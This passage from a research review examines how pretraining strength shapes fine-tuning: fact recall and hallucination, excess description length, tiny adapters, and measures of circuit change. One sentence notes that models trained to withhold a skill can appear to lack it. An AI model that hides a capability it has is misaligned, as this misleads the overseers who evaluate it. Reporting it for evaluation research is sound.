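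Prior strength also helps to predict which facts a model loses. Of the 43 Gene Ontology codes that the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once. Training on a code cut its rate of loss by about 90%. In the preprint, latent knowledge had no clear effect on loss, but the interval of 0.16 to 4.65 is consistent with a large effect in either direction. In the journal version, the share of samples that were right before training averaged 38% for the codes the model lost and 60% for those it kept.

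Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar gradient in a much larger experiment. They repeated the 2024 set-up with two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on facts outside the training data fell by about 13 points for HighlyKnown facts and about 21 for MaybeKnown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts held up, but accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to 5%. Training on facts a model knows well can therefore also make weakly known facts harder to recall. This seems to conflict with the gain on the held-back Gene Ontology codes.

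Training on new text can also change a model's answers to unrelated prompts. This spillover can be predicted before training, and it is smaller when the text fits what the model already expects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text claiming that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model was more likely to call sand or polluted water vermilion. They measured spillover as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. Of the eight predictors they tried, the best was the probability that the model gave the keyword in the new text before training. Spillover was common when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and rare above it, in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama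 models alike.

### Speed of learning and kind of change

These studies support a graded link between prior strength and speed of learning. The learning curves can't show that the model amplifies the facts it half knows and builds something new for the rest, because a head start alone would produce the same pattern.

Suppose each code is a single word, and the right code starts with a probability of 10% for one term and 0.1% for another. To reach a probability of one half, the right code's logit must rise by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for the first term and ln(0.999/0.001) = 6.9 for the second. Training pushes the logit up in proportion to the model's error, which starts at about the same value for both terms, 0.9 and 0.999. The second code would therefore take about three times as long to learn, even if training changed the network in the same way for both.

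Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi offer a similar explanation. They suggest that latent knowledge narrows the range of codes the model has to choose from, and that training moves probability towards the correct one. They describe this as somewhat speculative and acknowledge that they did not examine the model's logits, weight updates or internal representations.

Kaplan and colleagues come closer to this kind of change because they restricted which weights training could update. This table gives the percentage of facts that the smallest Qwen model answered correctly after training.

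| Weights trained | Known facts in the training data | Unknown facts in the training data | Known facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads only | 94.6 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| MLPs only | 99.7 | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| All weights | 99.0 | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| All weights, with no unknown facts | 99.9 | None | 95.8 |

Adjusting the attention heads was enough for the model to give facts it already knew in the new question format. It was not enough for new facts, which the model learned only when training could change the MLPs. (One passage in the appendices states that training all the attention weights together does not protect known facts, which contradicts these figures.)

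This is the best evidence in these studies that prior knowledge affects the kind of change as well as its speed, but it is only partial. Training the MLPs alone also handled the known facts, so the experiment doesn't show which weights handle those facts when all of them are trained. And Kaplan and colleagues trained only on the two extremes, HighlyKnown and Unknown, so nobody has run this test on the half-known facts for which the hypothesis makes its most interesting prediction.

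Even learning a wholly unknown fact may not require a new mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues model recall as a single store that links each subject's key, a list of numbers representing the subject, to an answer. Training on a new fact adds an entry and also shifts the scores, or logits, of answers for other subjects, in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the new one. Suppose learning that an invented town, Bergadena, is in Greece raises the logit for Greece by 2 on questions about Bergadena. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, the logit for Greece also rises by 1.4 on questions about Milan. If Italy was ahead by only 1 on those questions, the model now answers that Milan is in Greece.

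The model of recall predicts that new names resembling real places will do more damage than random labels, and Kaplan and colleagues found that they do. After training on a million invented places, accuracy on real ones fell by 39 points when the new names resembled real ones and by at most 4 when they were random strings. The model also predicts that a fact with a larger lead over its rivals will survive more interference, which fits the smaller losses among HighlyKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it describes how the network behaves as a whole without identifying which weights store the facts.

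If this account is roughly right, learning a new fact adds an entry to a lookup that the base model already performs. The categories of amplification and new mechanism suit a skill such as tracking boxes, but they don't sort single facts well, because the fact was absent from the base model while the computation that retrieves it was already there.

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of several small models, including GPT-2, on invented biographies and tracked the circuits the models used to recall the new facts. The models learned new facts about people they already knew something about faster than facts about complete strangers. The circuits changed quickly at first and then settled, and after that the models improved mostly by refining existing connections. However, this was continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and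 Ou and colleagues found the circuits with EAP-IG, whose edge scores can vary a good deal from one sample of questions to another.

Recalling a medical code is also a poor substitute for a skill. A model that can add has a procedure that works on sums it hasn't seen, and fine-tuning can wrap, strengthen or replace that procedure, but knowing the code for ataxia doesn't help a model with the code for tremor. This lack of structure lets researchers score and time each fact cleanly, but it also means they can't apply the results to arithmetic or reasoning, where practising one problem can make a model better at another.

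## How to measure pretraining strength

Researchers usually measure a base model's capabilities by its accuracy on a set of questions, but a model that has a capability may score no better than one that lacks it. For example, two base models might get every question in a chemistry quiz wrong, one because it has learned chemistry but continues the list of questions instead of answering them, and the other because it hasn't learned chemistry. A few worked answers would probably be enough to get the first model to answer correctly, while the second would need to learn the subject.

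In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning elicitation if it brings out a capability the model already has, and teaching if it adds a new one. Both can start from the same accuracy and raise it as the training data grows, so neither the starting accuracy nor a rising learning curve distinguishes them. Models trained to withhold a skill, such as those Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025), can appear to lack it entirely.

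Accuracy also depends on how researchers run the test. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives two starting scores for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K word problems. The score is 76% in the main experiment and 88.2% in a table that takes its starting scores from another research group. After training, the model gets about 91% or 92% in either case, so fine-tuning seems to add about 15 points to the first starting score but about 4 to the second.

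Worked examples in the prompt give a fairer picture of a base model. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. A simple method that gives the model its own earlier predictions as examples, and makes them logically consistent with each other, closed 83% to 100% of that gap without any correct labels. Since the labels came from the model, it must already have been capable of most of the extra accuracy. The post also reports that when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels began to outperform the method, probably because larger runs also teach the model something new.

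### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway and colleagues measure, in bits, how much a model takes in from its training data on the way to its final performance. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, its loss on that example is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit when the probability is one half, 2 bits when it is one quarter, and 6 bits when it is 1 in 64.

They explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a base model and agree on a training recipe. Alice has the questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers the model gives higher probability, so an answer with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it. The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the losses on each example just before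 the model trains on it. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without her sending any weights.

Some of what Alice sent is of no further use to Bob, because even the trained model can't predict new answers perfectly. The rest has become better predictions. This remainder is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. If the model goes through the data more than once, the later passes can lower L_test but add nothing to the sum, because Bob already has the answers.

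Consider two invented runs of ten examples. Both models start at a loss of 6 bits.

| | Quick run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on example 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Loss on example 2 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Loss on examples 3 to 10 | 0.2 each | 5.2, falling evenly to 2.4 |
| Sum of the ten losses | 8.6 | 42 |
| Final test loss | 0.2 | 2 |
| Ten times the test loss | 2 | 20 |
| EDL | 6.6 bits | 22 bits |

At the end of the quick run, the model assigns a probability of about 87% to a typical right answer, compared with 25% at the end of the slow run. The quick run produced the better model from less than a third of the information, as one would expect if it elicited a capability and the slow run was teaching one.

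A low EDL on its own is not evidence of elicitation. A model that learns nothing from ten examples, with a loss of 6 throughout and a test loss of 6, has an EDL of 60 − 60 = 0. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is also zero when the training answers are random, however much the model memorises them. It is more useful to compare the bits absorbed with the resulting drop in loss. The quick run absorbed 6.6 bits and lowered the loss by 5.8, or about 1.1 bits absorbed per bit of improvement. The slow run absorbed 22 bits and lowered the loss by 4, or 5.5 bits absorbed per bit of improvement.

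One example can be enough for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues point out that the question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight such readings, and the first training example fits only one of them. The example had a probability of 1 in 8, so encoding it takes 3 bits. Those 3 bits only identify which reading to use, and the model can then apply all the arithmetic it learned in pretraining.

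### How EDL changes as the data grows

A researcher can also repeat the fine-tuning with progressively more examples and track the EDL per example. If fine-tuning elicits a capability the model already has, EDL per example falls steadily, because the first few examples provide most of the information and the rest are redundant. If fine-tuning teaches a new capability, EDL per example may rise before it falls.

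Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model. Suppose a task involves K separate concepts, and each training example shows one of them at random. A question about a concept the model hasn't met costs Δ bits more than a question about one it has. After a few examples, the model has learned a few concepts, but nearly every new question is about some other concept, so the test loss hardly moves and little of what the model absorbed counts towards EDL. As more concepts become familiar, the test loss falls and the earlier examples start to pay off. With u = n/K, the expected value is

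EDL per example = (Δ/u) × [1 − (1 + u)e⁻ᵘ].

For 50 concepts and a difference of 4 bits, this gives 0.35 bits per example with 10 examples, 1.19 with 90, and 0.40 with 500. The peak comes at about 1.8 examples per concept, when the examples have covered roughly five in six concepts.

The researchers present these models as illustrations, not as descriptions of how neural networks learn, and they say only that EDL per example may rise during teaching. A curve that falls from the beginning therefore fits elicitation but doesn't prove it, especially if even the smallest training set was past the peak.

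### What can mislead

Many tasks combine a skill with an answer format. If the training answers read "The answer is 12", the words before the number are surprising at first but soon become predictable, so they add bits unrelated to arithmetic. It isn't clear whether this makes EDL per example rise or fall early in training. The main text of the EDL paper describes it falling while the model learns the format, then rising as the model learns the skill. A derivation in the appendix has it rising while the model learns both. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

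Average loss can also hide what a model learns about rare inputs. A rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of all questions improves the average loss by only π × Δ. If a model learns how leap years work, and this saves 5 bits on 1% of questions about dates, the improvement is 0.05 bits per date question. Fine-tuning could therefore build a wholly new mechanism for a rare case and barely change the average loss.

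EDL also depends on the training recipe. At a much lower learning rate, the model and data from the quick run could give something like the slow run, because the losses would fall more gradually. At a lower rate still, the model would learn almost nothing and the EDL would drop towards zero. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a strength, because recipes differ in how efficiently they extract information, and they advise researchers to keep the recipe fixed in any comparison. But the dependence is a problem for measuring pretraining strength, which should be a property of the base model.

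EDL is also noisy when the sample is small. Its standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so the uncertainty per example shrinks slowly, and a single run on ten examples is very weak evidence. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting the variation between runs. They add that EDL can become negative if the model is trained until it overfits.

A more important limit for the question of wrappers is that EDL measures changes in loss, and a lower loss does not always mean a better model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* trained chat models of three sizes on as few as 29 examples of another model's reasoning. The two smaller models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved their loss on held-out data, but their reasoning scores barely rose or fell. Only the 32-billion-parameter model's scores rose substantially.

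EDL also doesn't show which capability fine-tuning has drawn on, because it compares the training examples with new questions from the same source. The kitchen scale that measures volume correctly as long as every cup holds water would therefore look like a clear case of elicitation, although weighing is only weakly relevant to volume. A researcher could catch this by also measuring the loss on questions where the shortcut fails, as the scale would with a cup of honey. Donoway and colleagues state that a high or low EDL doesn't reveal how a model makes its predictions, and that two models with similar EDL may differ greatly inside.

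### Does EDL track what the model already knew?

The most convincing check would be to change a model's prior capability deliberately and see whether EDL changes too. Donoway and colleagues describe such an experiment in a preview of their empirical work. They first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then fine-tuned them on a task that needed it. Having the skill beforehand reduced the information the task required by a factor of 10 to 100, so that what had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation. When they randomly shuffled the training answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. The experiments covered arithmetic and reasoning in Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models.

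*Bits That Count* (2026) extends the evidence to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many elicitation cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. Teaching required orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance.

This shows that EDL responds to prior knowledge, but not that fine-tuning leaves the old mechanism in place when EDL is low, because the experiment again measured the amount of information and not what happened inside the network.

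Both works also connect bits to the number of weights that training may change. Donoway and colleagues find that a small adapter, such as a LoRA matrix, starts to lag behind full fine-tuning once it has to absorb more than a certain number of bits per trained parameter. The limit is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching. Elicitation can still need fewer parameters overall because it requires fewer bits. For example, an elicitation task that requires 10 bits needs 200 parameters at 0.05 bits per parameter, while a teaching task that requires 10,000 bits needs 10,000 parameters at 1 bit per parameter. Donoway and colleagues describe the limits as observations, and neither the exact values nor the reason for them is settled.

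### How few numbers training has to change

If an adapter's capacity limits what a model can learn, researchers can measure pretraining strength by finding the smallest adapter that still lets the model reach its best score. If training only a handful of parameters is enough, the model probably had most of the skill already, because so few parameters can't store a new one.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a conference paper from 2025, uses this idea. The researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and measured the share of the performance gap that this recovered:

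(score with few parameters − base score) / (score with full fine-tuning − base score).

If the base model scores 40% and full fine-tuning raises that to 80%, a score of 60% recovers half the gap and a score of 78% recovers 95% of it. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This held across tasks, model sizes and model families, and for reasoning models.

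At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is too little to describe how to solve a new kind of problem from scratch, but plenty to point a model towards something it can already do. The researchers think of each parameter as a code for reaching knowledge the model already has. They describe their results as upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might work with fewer.

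Morris and colleagues went further by designing an adapter that can shrink to a single trained number. For each weight matrix W, they use

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of W and represent its main directions. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. The experiments on GSM8K compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

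| Trained numbers | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that an example solution contains many details, such as wording, that are irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that the model has to store them all because it can't distinguish the ones that matter. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but all of it concerns success. Reinforcement learning may also need smaller updates because it works from solutions the model already writes some of the time, as the comparisons of success over many attempts suggested.

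So the same base model on the same task needs very different numbers of parameters depending on the training method. A small number under reinforcement learning can't be compared with a large number under supervised fine-tuning. Even within one method, the best learning rate changes with adapter size, so Morris and colleagues searched for it separately at each size.

These tiny adapters also complicate the idea of a wrapper. The 13 trained numbers take up only 26 bytes, but the model has far more weight matrices than trained numbers, so each number has to act on many matrices at once. The change is therefore small but not localised, whereas a wrapper would be both. Amplification describes it better, though nobody has traced the circuits of such a model before and after fine-tuning.

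### Accuracy doesn't predict the budget

Morris and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen models on harder mathematics, and averaged each model's scores over six benchmarks. Their results can be used to compare starting accuracy with the number of parameters needed. The last column gives the share of the gap that each model recovered with about 200 trained parameters.

| Model | Before training | About 200 numbers | All weights | Share of gap recovered |
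|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 45.0% (252 numbers) | 48.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% (196 numbers) | 59.5% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% (196 numbers) | 55.2% | 87% |

If starting accuracy determined how easily training could bring out a capability, the mathematics model would have recovered a share between those of the other two, but it recovered far less than either. It recovered 70% with 392 numbers, so the shortfall is real but can be reduced. Some of the six benchmarks are small (AIME 2024 has 30 problems), which makes the shares noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap.

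*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures a task's complexity for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score using that model. The program can contain training examples, adapter weights or a prompt. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, models with only pretraining could perform strongly, but often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to do so. After post-training, the stages of fine-tuning that turn a base model into a finished product, less than a kilobyte was enough. These lengths are estimates, because nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program.

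If that is right, a parameter count taken on a chat model measures the combined effect of pretraining and post-training, so it is weak evidence of the base model's pretraining strength. Several of the smallest budgets in the literature, including the 13 numbers, were measured on models that had already been instruction-tuned.

Model size matters too. In the experiments with 29 reasoning examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gained little, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained substantially, even with a rank-1 LoRA adapter that had 0.03% as many trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues likewise found that larger models reach 95% of their best performance with smaller updates. However, a 7-billion-parameter model gained a lot from 13 trained numbers. The training methods differed again, since the 29 examples were another model's reasoning.

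### Ten measures compared

Pretraining strength covers both how strong a base model's capability is and how easy it is to elicit. A base model that scores 20% with no examples and 80% with ten has a strong capability that is hard to elicit, while one that scores 20% and 25% has a weak capability. No single number can capture both strength and ease of elicitation, and most existing measures reflect only one.

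| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Possible before fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top answer | What the model does by default with one prompt | Skills hidden by the format or withheld | Yes |
| Accuracy with worked examples | What the model can do once it knows the task | Skills that a few examples don't bring out | Yes |
| Probability of the right answer | Near misses that accuracy counts as failures | Right answers in other words | Yes |
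| Success in many samples | Answers the model gives rarely | Whether a success was luck or sound reasoning | Yes |
| Probes | Information present in the activations | Whether the model uses that information | Yes |
| Frequency in the pretraining data | How much chance the model had to learn | What it actually learned | Yes, if the data is available |
| Circuit faithfulness | Whether known components reproduce the behaviour | Whether the behaviour is correct | Yes |
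| Steps of reverse fine-tuning | How quickly an old capability returns | How strong it was to begin with | No |
| Parameters needed | How small a change brings the skill out | Differences between training methods | No |
| EDL | How much information training had to add | The mechanism, and skills for rare inputs | No |

The probability a model gives the right answer is the most sensitive measure that doesn't involve fine-tuning, because it separates a model that almost gets a question right from one that is nowhere close. It works best when the answer is a single word. A model that gives each of 20 successive words a probability of 90% gives the whole sentence only 12%. Probability is also split between different ways of writing the same answer, such as "12" and "twelve".

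Sampling many answers avoids the problem of wording if a program can check them. It also detects knowledge that the top answer doesn't show. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used this method to identify latent knowledge of medical codes.

Circuit faithfulness doesn't measure pretraining strength, since Pythia's circuits were faithful even when the model got most of the sums wrong. It is more useful after fine-tuning, for testing whether the model still relies on the old circuit.

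Reverse fine-tuning means training a fine-tuned model back towards its original task and counting the steps until the old behaviour returns. Jain and colleagues used it on their counting models. It can show that a capability survived, but it can only be done after fine-tuning, so it can't be used to predict the effect of that fine-tuning from the strength of the capability.

### The circularity problem

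The bottom three measures in the table all need a fine-tuning run, so they are risky predictors of what fine-tuning does. If a researcher defines a strong capability as one that training can bring out by changing very few parameters, then the claim that training on strong capabilities changes very few parameters is true by definition.

EDL has a milder form of the same problem. If the training loss never rises above its starting value L₀, each of the n examples adds at most L₀ − L_test, so EDL can't exceed n × (L₀ − L_test). For example, if a base model starts with a loss of 0.3 bits and ends with a test loss of 0.2 bits, its EDL over ten examples is at most 1 bit. When the base model already does a task well by default, EDL has to be small, whatever fine-tuning did to the circuit.

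This objection applies only to using a low EDL as evidence that a strong capability makes fine-tuning a thin wrapper, not to using EDL to measure teaching and elicitation. A low EDL could indicate that the capability was strong (the predictor) or that the change was small (the outcome), but the same test can't use it for both.

Measures taken before fine-tuning can also mislead if the outcome is closely tied to them by arithmetic. As the medical codes example showed, the starting probability of the right answer almost determines how many training steps it takes to make that answer the most likely one. Speed of learning is therefore a poor outcome to test when starting probability is the predictor.

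Measuring EDL and circuit change in the same run can also create a false link between them. A high learning rate makes the losses fall quickly, which lowers the EDL and makes the capability look strong. It also moves the weights further and could change the circuit more. Across runs with different learning rates, strong capabilities would then appear to go with large circuit changes, even if strength had no effect. Other settings could produce a false link in the opposite direction. To use EDL as a predictor, a researcher could estimate it on one copy of the model and measure circuit changes in a second copy trained on different examples.

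Researchers can best avoid circularity by setting the strength of the capability directly, so that they know the difference in strength without inferring it from the fine-tuning run. Jain and colleagues did this by controlling how often pretraining asked their models to count the letter that fine-tuning would later ask for, and Donoway and colleagues did it by training models on multiplication before the main task. If someone traced the circuits in Donoway and colleagues' models and found that those with the early multiplication training reused more of their old circuits than those without it, the result would support the hypothesis without assuming it.

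### Measuring the change separately

Researchers have several ways to measure how wrapper-like a change is. Some metrics, such as Chen and colleagues' Circuit Distance and Wang and colleagues' edge change rate, measure only the size of the change. Both need a baseline for how much a circuit varies between samples of questions.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, define a measure of size that doesn't require finding a circuit. They run the fine-tuned model on a prompt. At each layer, they also feed the same incoming activations to the base model's version of that layer. The base layer's output is the pretraining component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. They add up each component over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compare the lengths of the two totals:

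TuCo = ‖fine-tuning total‖ / (‖pretraining total‖ + ‖fine-tuning total‖).

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the pretraining total is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the fine-tuning total has length 1.25, TuCo is 1.25/(5 + 1.25), or 0.2. TuCo is zero only when the fine-tuning total is zero, either because the two versions of each layer give the same output or because their differences cancel out across the layers.

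The length of the fine-tuning total doesn't show what kind of change fine-tuning made. A total of (0.75, 1) points in the same direction as (3, 4) and makes the base model's output 25% stronger, which is what simple amplification might look like. A total of (−1, 0.75) has the same length but points at a right angle to (3, 4), so it adds something that the base output did not contain. TuCo is 0.2 in both cases. The differences at each layer are more useful than the final ratio for recognising a wrapper, because a localised change should show up in only a few layers.

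Other tests examine what kind of change fine-tuning made. The table shows the result each test should give if fine-tuning made only one kind of change. In real models, fine-tuning often makes several kinds at once.

| Test on the fine-tuned model | Wrapper | Amplification | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the base model's circuit alone | Gives the old answer | Gives the new answer most of the time | Fails at the new task |
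| Delete a few neurons | Old behaviour returns | Performance slips back towards the base model's | New behaviour may disappear, old behaviour may not return |
| Fine-tune back towards the old task | Old behaviour returns quickly | Little to restore | Depends on whether the old mechanism survived |
| Train only the strength of existing components | Recovers little of the gain | Recovers most of the gain | Recovers little of the gain |
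| Change the old capability's output by patching | New answer changes with it | New answer changes with it | New answer stays the same |

*exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, another LessWrong post, proposes training only the strength of components a network already has. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into many small components, each of which matters only for certain kinds of input. The researcher picks a few that seem related to the task and trains how strongly each one acts, whereas LoRA adds new matrices. If this recovered most of what full fine-tuning achieves, it would be hard to claim that the task needed a new mechanism. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because the researcher might have picked the wrong components.

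A rougher version of the same test restricts which weights training may change. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention heads and found that the model could give known facts in a new format but could not learn new facts. Venhoff and colleagues instead test for reuse with hybrid models, measuring how much of a thinking model's gain a steered base model can recover.

Deleting neurons and reverse fine-tuning both show whether the old capability is still there, but not that the new behaviour depends on it. Suppose the manufacturer of the kitchen scale leaves the weighing mechanism alone and adds a separate device that works out volume with a camera, plus a switch that displays the volume instead of the weight. Removing the switch would bring the weight back at once, just as removing a wrapper would, even though the volume reading doesn't come from the weight.

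Patching can separate these cases. A researcher would make the sensor read 500 grams instead of 300 and watch the display. If the volume reading changes in proportion, the new behaviour depends on the old capability, and if it stays the same, something else produces it. In a fine-tuned language model, the researcher would patch in the old capability's result from another prompt and check whether the new answer changes to match. This requires knowing where the base model keeps that result, which researchers have worked out for tasks such as tracking what is in each box but not for most of the skills companies fine-tune for.
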